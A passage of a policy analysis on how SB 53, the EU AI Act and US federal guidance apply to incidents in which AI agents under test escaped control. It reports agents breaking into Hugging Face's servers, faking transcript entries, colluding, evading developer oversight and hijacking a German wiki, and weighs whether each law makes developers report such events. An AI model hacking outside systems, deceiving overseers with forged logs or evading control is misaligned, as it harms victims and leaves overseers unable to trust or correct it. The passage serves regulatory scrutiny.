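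ExploitGym was designed to measure how well agents could break into specified software. Arnold and Llerena conclude that this element is arguably met, because the test was not designed to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. OpenAI also instructed its agents to use only the specified weakness, which supports this conclusion.

The test of Anthropic's Mythos model in April would be a harder case. The researcher had asked the model to escape, so the exclusion might cover any deception it used to get out, but not any it used afterwards to reach the wider internet.

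The last element is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argue that greater autonomous hacking ability increases risk, but that most improvements in AI models do too. They consider an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries to be far short of the mass casualties or property damage in the statute.

The opposing case is stronger than they acknowledge. SB 53 lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as dangerous conduct, and the July agents did both, in large numbers and within hours. But they did little damage to Hugging Face's customers, and they were running without the protections that OpenAI applies to its products. SB 53 also gives no baseline for judging whether a risk has increased, so a developer that already expected its models to be capable of such an attack might argue that the attack demonstrated nothing new.

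The word "demonstrates" is a further difficulty, because the deception itself must reveal the increased risk. The agents' ability to break into servers is better evidence of danger than a few faked log entries. This element would probably fail if a court considered only the faked entries, but it could go either way if the court considered the whole attack. SB 53 requires courts to construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which favours considering the whole attack.

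California's emergency office has taken the narrower position. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. In the quoted remark, Snow does not specify which requirement the attack failed to meet. He spoke 16 days before the public learned about the faked transcripts. The office's position is not final, because the attorney general decides whether to sue over a failure to report and a court would decide what the law means.

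If OpenAI did have a duty to report, its deadline was probably 4 August, 15 days after it and Hugging Face realised that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI may not have known about the faked entries by then. Arnold and Llerena consider it a basic design flaw that a developer has to know whether a model was deceptive and how much risk has increased before it knows whether to report. Reporting is supposed to help answer those questions. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report after learning more, but this doesn't help if the developer never filed one.

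The same doubts apply to incidents that came to light in the months after the attack. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had accessed outside organisations' systems without authorisation, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

### Separate duties on internal use

SB 53 regulates internal use mainly through duties that apply before anything goes wrong. All of them fall on large frontier developers.

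SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This is the closest the law comes to a direct rule on agents that evade control inside a laboratory. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

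SB 53 does not define "internal use" or "extensively", so it is unclear whether the July test counts as extensive internal use. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, and most of the attackers ran on that model. Whether the use was extensive therefore depends on whether one counts people or agents. A developer could also argue that an evaluation is part of development, not internal use.

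Large developers must also send the emergency office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the office. This applies even if no harm has occurred, so California could in principle have learned from these summaries about agents that were reaching the internet from OpenAI's training runs in May.

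Whether they would have done so depends on what OpenAI chose to assess. SB 53 sets no minimum requirements for an assessment, and a summary need not list individual failures. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to assess risks less rigorously, or not at all, when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard. A developer that made no assessment might still breach its own published framework, but the state would have to notice the missing summary and ask about it.

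The public cannot see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law and open only to staff with a specific need to know. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual anonymised report on critical safety incidents, but this report need not cover the summaries. The state may share incident reports and employees' complaints with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but this provision does not mention the summaries either. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits, using Illinois as their example, because evidence about the most capable unreleased models may be more useful to federal officials than to a state agency.

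### The attorney general and developers' own promises

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the July attack. Mission Local, which reports the announcement, does not say which law the investigation is based on. One possible basis is SB 53, which lets him seek penalties if a large developer fails to report an incident, publish or submit a required document, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance.

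The definition of a critical safety incident affects only whether OpenAI failed to report one, so Bonta could accept the emergency office's view of the attack and still examine whether OpenAI kept its published promises. He would have an obvious reason to look at the 27 June alert, because staff saw agents using the package server as a route into the network and let the test continue. Whether this broke a promise depends on what OpenAI's framework said. Bonta may also have powers outside SB 53, including any from his agreement with OpenAI over its conversion to a for-profit company, which KQED mentions.

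SB 53 does not empower the emergency office to demand logs, inspect a laboratory or stop a model. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), the laws of all three states require a report but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. SB 53's only retention rule requires developers to keep, for five years, any passages they remove from a published document. The rule does not cover agents' transcripts, which the July investigators needed to establish what the agents had done.

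An earlier dispute over OpenAI's framework shows how hard it can be to hold a company to promises it wrote for itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards called for in its framework. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the framework called for safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

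OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework was ambiguous, but said the safety report released with the model clarified it. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

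Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release, and that an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The difference between clarifying a framework and changing it matters legally because SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law also gives developers a defence for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not for failing to follow their frameworks. OpenAI's belief that it was reading its own wording correctly would therefore not necessarily protect it if a court disagreed.

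The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint concerned precautions against a model's own misconduct and did not depend on an incident having occurred, so the duty to follow a framework is broader than the duty to report. The framework duty is also less predictable, because a developer can keep a vague promise more easily than a precise one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a low floor because a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice and communicate honestly about it, and can change the plan when needed.

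### How far transparency can go

Two think-tank reports published in autumn 2026 defend the general approach. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because AI develops too quickly for fixed rules to keep up. This is a good reason to keep detailed safety procedures out of statutes, but a weaker reason to limit incident reports, because requiring developers to report more incidents to the state would not tell them how to build or test their models.

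Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, call SB 53 a critical first step. They see it as a way to collect evidence before governments commit to stricter policies. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. But they add that California will need to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law: one to California's emergency office, one to Anthropic, and one, an adviser, to OpenAI.

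SB 53 probably does not provide enough of the checking that this approach depends on. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 support this objection. The details of the July attack came from OpenAI and from investigators it had given access, and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came from an outside group. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed the bill, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

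SB 53 requires regular review of only some of its definitions, although Newsom's office has defended it as a law designed to be updated. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These reviews could change which companies the law covers without changing what they must report, because SB 53 does not require anyone to review the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature can still amend that definition at any time.

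New York may be able to adjust its rules more easily, because its new AI office can issue regulations and guidance. The office could explain when a company has "determined" that an incident occurred, or what evidence demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. Regulations would still have to fit the statute, so they could not easily remove a requirement of death or injury written into it.

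## Does the EU AI Act reach a failure that begins inside a model?

The European Union (EU) AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, defines a reportable incident by the resulting harm, whether an attacker, a user or the AI system itself caused it. OpenAI notified EU authorities of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. California's emergency office considered the same attack too minor to report there. But the EU Act mainly regulates products on the European market, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such a model.

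### Separate rules for systems and models

The Act distinguishes AI systems from the models inside them. A system is a working application, such as a hospital's diagnostic program. A model is the trained component that produces the system's outputs, and many systems can use the same model.

The Act treats AI systems as "high-risk" in areas such as medical devices, recruitment and critical infrastructure. Its strictest duties for "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task, apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

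The table compares the incident rules. A "provider" develops a system or model and supplies it under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system.

| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors | The provider, after the system is on the market (Article 72), and the deployer during use (Article 26(5)) | The provider, which must track and document serious incidents (Article 55) |
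| Who reports | The provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | The provider |
| Recipient | Usually the national authority where the incident occurred | The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Deadline | 15 days, or less for the gravest incidents (Article 73) | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most duties (Article 99) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Article 101) |
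| In force | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision, has the detailed deadlines for high-risk systems. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. It has at most 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A long internal inquiry should not extend these deadlines, as it might New York's.

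Deployers who discover a serious incident must tell the provider first. According to the law firm Freshfields, under the Commission's draft guidance a provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours, and the deployer then takes over the provider's duties. The Commission also does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This should make companies less reluctant to file one.

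After the report, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. SB 53 has no comparable protection for evidence.

Almost none of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 73 itself took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, but it probably has no high-risk systems to cover until the classification rules apply.

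The rules do not apply to systems already on the market when they start, unless the systems' design later changes significantly. A diagnostic program that a company first sells in 2027 and never redesigns could therefore be exempt permanently. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also added Article 75(1a), which changes who receives some reports. If the same company develops both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model it runs on, the company reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. The rule would cover a recruitment agent that OpenAI built on its own model, but not one that another company built on the same model. It excludes several kinds of system, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure.

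The Omnibus also closes a gap in the penalties. Article 99 lists the duties whose breach can bring a company a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but Article 73 is not among them. Member states must set their own penalties for breaches of unlisted duties. For systems under the AI Office, the Omnibus extends the €15 million or 3% maximum to a breach of any provision.

### Which harms count

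Under the Act, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four kinds of harm. They appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
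- the infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition does not mention attackers, users' intentions or security breaches. If a diagnostic program misses a tumour and the patient dies, the death counts whether the program made a mistake or a hacker tampered with it. Unlike the loss-of-control trigger in SB 53, the definition also covers events that hurt nobody, such as serious damage to property.

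The July attack does not clearly fit any of these categories. Nobody was injured, the known damage to Hugging Face was small, and any disruption was hardly irreversible. The best argument for including it is that it may have infringed fundamental rights, the only category that does not require serious harm. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The agents opened five customer datasets and collected login credentials, so OpenAI might have had to report a breach of data protection law. That would depend on what the data contained and whose legal obligations the agents' conduct infringed.

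Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the July attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) does not settle the reporting threshold for models, because it was written for high-risk systems and expressly leaves out the duty of general-purpose model providers.

The word "indirectly" should cover most of what agents do. If an agent publishes a hospital's passwords without being told to, and a criminal uses them to shut down the hospital's equipment, the agent's conduct has indirectly led to the harm patients suffer. The same reasoning applies when one agent passes work to another, as the July agents did.

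The definition covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction. A developer would therefore have only a weak objection that an agent which pursues an approved goal by forbidden means has not malfunctioned, because it behaves as its training shaped it to. The definition also concerns AI systems, whereas the developer's duty under Article 55 concerns models. This difference is the basis for a better objection, but it would fail in most cases too, because a model with tools and a working environment, like the July agents, is probably a system.

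The definition excludes near misses because an incident must lead to harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Both gaps matter for agents, which can repeat a minor violation thousands of times.

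The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of AI developers, defends leaving near misses out of mandatory reporting. It argues that voluntary information-sharing is generally better for finding and analysing less severe events. Voluntary sharing relies on developers to recognise which events matter. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, so they would probably not have shared that warning voluntarily.

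### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The Code's chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

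- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Loss of control, unlike the weapons risk, can arise without anyone misusing the model. The Code lists deception and resistance to new goals among the possible causes of loss of control. It also treats collusion between AI models, like that among the July agents, as a possible source of systemic risk.

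For each of the four risks, a signatory must test the model, estimate the danger and decide whether it is acceptable. Kwon and Casper explain that the signatory sets its own risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk. The signatory must update its assessment if the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because the model gains new tools or more computing power when it runs. The signatory also judges which changes are material, so it could treat a series of small expansions in an agent's permissions as too minor to require an update.

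The Code's incident rules are more precise than the Act's. Signatories must look for serious incidents in outside sources such as press reports and research papers, and give users and other developers a way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Their reports must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. The deadline for the first report depends on the severity of the incident and runs from when they learn that their model was involved. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

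| Result of the model's involvement | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights by an outsider or the model itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

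The cybersecurity row goes beyond the four harms in the Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likewise counts major breaches such as cyberattacks among the Code's serious incidents. The July attack qualifies under this row, so there is no need to argue about property or personal data. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were behind the attack, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. The date of its notice to the EU is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met that deadline.

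A company that hasn't signed the Code still has to comply with Article 55. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect its model from intruders, report serious incidents without undue delay, and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, would therefore still have to report serious incidents. But the Code's deadlines would not bind a company that hasn't signed, and the company could argue that a cyberattack is not a serious incident unless it causes one of the Act's four harms.

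The Commission has published a reporting template for all such providers. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes it as a way to show compliance with Article 55, with fields that match the information the Code requires. The template may bring the content of non-signatories' reports closer to what the Code requires, though perhaps not their timing.

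### Internal use and the research exclusions

The Act starts to apply to AI systems and AI models at different points. It covers a provider that places a system on the EU market or "puts it into service", which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company in Paris that builds a system only for its own staff can therefore come under the Act. But for general-purpose models, the provision on scope refers only to placing them on the market.

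Two exclusions further limit the Act's reach. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Kwon and Casper read both exclusions narrowly. In their view, Article 2(6) protects scientific projects, such as models built to study dangerous behaviour, but should not protect a company that uses AI to speed up work on its next commercial product. They argue that Article 2(8) covers only what happens before a system is deployed, whether inside or outside the company, so it may stop applying once staff rely on the system for real work.

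They also point to Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble. Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most models need tools and other software around them before employees can use them, so this would bring most internal models within the Act.

The rest of the recital excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to its products or services and people's rights are not affected. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A recital can help courts interpret a law, but it cannot override the law's articles. The Act's own definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

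The case for covering internal use is weaker because a company's own use counts only if it takes place "in the Union". If a developer's staff use an unreleased agent only in California, the company has not put it into service in the EU, and the recital's argument may not apply. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. But reporting for a system is mandatory only if the system is high-risk, and an agent that writes code or takes hacking tests is not obviously on the high-risk list.

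The July attack involved two models with different legal positions:

- GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. The exclusion for testing before release does not fit a model that is on the market. It ran few of the agents, but those agents took part in the break-in.
- The research model, which ran most of the agents, was unreleased. OpenAI can argue that it was still testing this model, that it never placed it on the market and that the Act therefore did not apply to it.

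OpenAI could reply that the agents using GPT-5.6 Sol were also part of a test, with fewer safeguards than customers get. But Article 2(8) depends on whether the model has reached the market, not on how the company is using it at the time, so the case for a reporting duty is much stronger if it rests on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission could not make this argument about a future incident that involved only unreleased models.

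The wider dispute became public in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the agents' attacks. According to Punto Informatico, some legal experts say the Act covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example.

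The official's position is sensible as policy, since a testing exemption is hard to justify once the effects reach outsiders, but the text of the Act supports it less clearly. Article 2(8) excludes testing "prior to" market placement, with no provision that an escape ends the exclusion. The exception for real-world testing offers some support, but it concerns trials that a company sets up outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave.

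Commission staff may have a second argument. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this to some extent, because it requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. This argument would let the Commission examine decisions made before anything escaped, such as OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July. But the Commission would still have to show that the model was within the Act's scope.

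### The AI Office's powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The reporting duty had already applied for a year. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers over model providers. The AI Office first requests documents and information. If these are not enough, it can gain access to a model and evaluate it. It can then require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk.

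In serious cases, the AI Office can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, according to the law firm WSGR. That would have done little about the research model, which was never on the market. An order to reduce risks might work better for models used internally. None of the listed powers expressly lets the office halt a training run or a test.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. The Office can search business premises, question staff, demand access to a system and order a company to preserve data, which could include agents' transcripts. A company that refuses to cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. But these powers cover systems, not models as such, and the right to enter premises applies only within the EU, so it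 doesn't extend to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

The AI Office may also be short of staff. The enforcing unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at technology companies. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, expected the Code's success to depend on political will and enforcement capacity.

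### The Commission's response to the incidents

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Neither set was specifically about the July attack, though the questions about outside evaluation and monitoring are relevant to it.

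In early September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on a different case. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some of the agents also tried to get around their restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site.

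The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must describe planned measures accurately. He would not say when OpenAI had filed the report, so we cannot judge whether the company reported the takeover without undue delay.

OpenAI did not file a formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, named after a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI's choices do not clarify the threshold either, since it reported the takeover of a dormant wiki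 but not this incident.

On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, convened the EU's panel of scientific experts on AI. Punto Informatico reports that she told them about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic soon afterwards. The Commission acknowledged only that it had asked the two companies for information.

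The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident cannot help in such cases.

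Bloomberg reports, citing unnamed people, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not until January 2027. The proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

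## What can US federal bodies examine and require?

US federal bodies have much weaker powers over AI developers than the European Commission, which can demand documents from a model's developer and fine it for refusing. No federal law or regulation requires developers to report safety incidents to the government, as policy researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin note in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The government can test models that developers agree to share, advise developers on handling incidents, and apply older laws on hacking and consumer protection. Since October 2026 the White House has also told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, though no federal statute requires this.

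### CAISSI's mandate

The main federal body that tests advanced models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its current name follows Trump's order on terminology.

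The 2025 change also gave the centre a new emphasis. In its announcement, the department told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. The tests were to focus on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, where the usual fear is misuse. The department also told the centre to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in foreign adversaries' AI systems. The department did not mention American models that misbehave without instruction.

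Tests of hacking ability are still relevant to such models, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions can use the same skills as one that a criminal directs. These tests measure how well an agent can hack, but a developer also needs to know how often it will hack unprompted.

The White House gave the centre a broader task in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It told NIST, including the centre, to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards and response frameworks. In slides for NIST's May workshop, Raunak and Cihon quote the plan's call for planning to limit the damage to critical services "if systems fail". A system can fail without an attacker, so the task includes failures that start inside the system. NIST describes the October practices on control incidents as progress on the plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.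 CISA said the practices were particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, and that description fits the July agents well.

The centre's powers have not grown along with the range of subjects it covers. It cannot demand a developer's logs, enter a laboratory or stop a training run, and it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. An executive order of June 2026 provides for government tests before models are released, but participation is voluntary, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. Tests tied to a release might never have included the research model behind most of the July attack.

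The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the framework as one for cybersecurity evaluations. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the government also tests for AI behaviour that no one instructed.

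The centre's budget is small for this work. Lee and Hedlin put it at $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one. The budget figures come from an opinion article, not an official account, and the two institutes have different duties.

The centre's independence is also in question. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published on 8 November. Closer contact might get a worrying test result to senior officials sooner, but it could also make the centre more reluctant to publish findings that embarrass the administration. No law guarantees the centre's access to models if developers or the White House lose interest.

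### The October practices as a reporting scheme

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) advises developers on what to do before, during and after a control incident. It recommends that they decide in advance which signs indicate an incident and how to score its severity, and that they set up a channel for outsiders to report problems.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that after an incident, developers keep the model's weights, saved copies from earlier in training, the test environment, network logs, and records of actions that the agent attempted but the safeguards rejected. The logs need time stamps, protection against tampering, and enough detail to reconstruct each agent's actions and reasoning. SB 53 does not require developers to keep these records.

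The table compares some of this advice with what happened in July, before the agencies published it.

| Advice | Events of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confirm that containment works before restarting agents | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, and agents were back on the internet a day later |
| Shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones | OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July but found a related model still running on 29 July |
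| Keep agents from interfering with logs | Some transcripts contained faked entries |
| Check key facts with people and with models from another family | Outside investigators delegated much of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack |
| Notify everyone whose systems the agents exploited, even if they were not the final target | Modal heard from Hugging Face, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved |
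| Notify the government | OpenAI says it contacted authorities but has not published the date |

Developers should give the affected parties' response teams timelines and transcripts of the agents' actions. They should then meet any legal duty to report, including duties to notify CISA and law enforcement. After that, the agencies ask developers to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should explain the agent's uninstructed actions as well as any damage to computer systems. Finally, developers should tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

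The scheme covers more events than the state or EU rules because it includes near misses and incidents that harm nobody. OpenAI would have had reason to report under it in May, when its agents first reached the internet without permission. But the agencies cannot punish a developer that reports nothing. The advice to meet existing legal duties also adds little when the developer has no such duty, as is often the case when its own agent is the intruder.

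The agencies say the practices are not legal guidance, but a court could still consider them in a negligence case. Frances Green, a lawyer who wrote the National Law Review article, expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and to shape contracts and insurance questionnaires. She belongs to a task force of NIST's AI consortium, so she may be inclined to rate its work highly.

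That possibility gives developers a reason to keep quiet. Hoefer points out that a candid report may reveal what engineers knew and which safeguards failed. Such a report would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it would help other developers prevent the next incident. Green notes that the practices do not address legal privilege, which can keep some internal investigations out of court. A company's lawyers might therefore recommend following the engineering advice but skipping the voluntary report.

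The most direct criticism of the practices comes from Ariel Parnes, who argues in TechRadar that they neglect the organisations that agents attack and leave these victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in persuading such organisations that they are unprepared.

His criticism is partly right. The agencies do ask developers to notify victims and share evidence with them, which is more than SB 53 requires. But this helps only once the developer knows its agents are responsible. For a week in July, Hugging Face investigated an intruder it could not identify, and OpenAI did not suspect its own agents. A reporting channel at each laboratory would have helped Hugging Face only if it had guessed the intruder was a model under test and asked the right company.

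### Separate guidance for attacks and malfunctions

In the longer term, NIST may divide its incident guidance into Part A, on cybersecurity incidents, and Part B, on misuse and malfunction, according to Internal Report 8621, its account of the May workshop. NIST announced the report in a bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The separate document NIST planned for straying agents closely matches the October practices.

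Ordinary malfunctions, such as a hospital program misreading scans or a customer service agent issuing wrong refunds, would fall under Part B, which makes their place in NIST's plans the least certain. Guidance for escaped agents already exists. NIST is still considering Part A, describes Part B only as possible, and has set no deadlines for any of the planned work, according to MeriTalk. Its work on monitoring such products is also at an early stage. In a March report for the agency, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote that best practices, tested methods and common terminology for monitoring released AI systems were only starting to emerge.

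Separating attacks from malfunctions makes sense because a secure system can still give a harmful answer, and a security team trained to look for intruders may not know how to investigate it. But responders would need to know the origin of an incident before choosing which guidance to follow. Hugging Face at first assumed that a person was misusing a model. Under NIST's plan, it could have used Part A immediately because its servers were the target, but OpenAI would also have needed the guidance on agents. The division will work better if NIST states in each part when responders should consult the other.

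Workshop participants also said that keeping evidence can conflict with protecting privacy. Prompts, outputs and records of an agent's tool use help investigators, but they may contain sensitive information. NIST plans to examine logging and information-sharing but has not decided how to balance evidence and privacy.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office.

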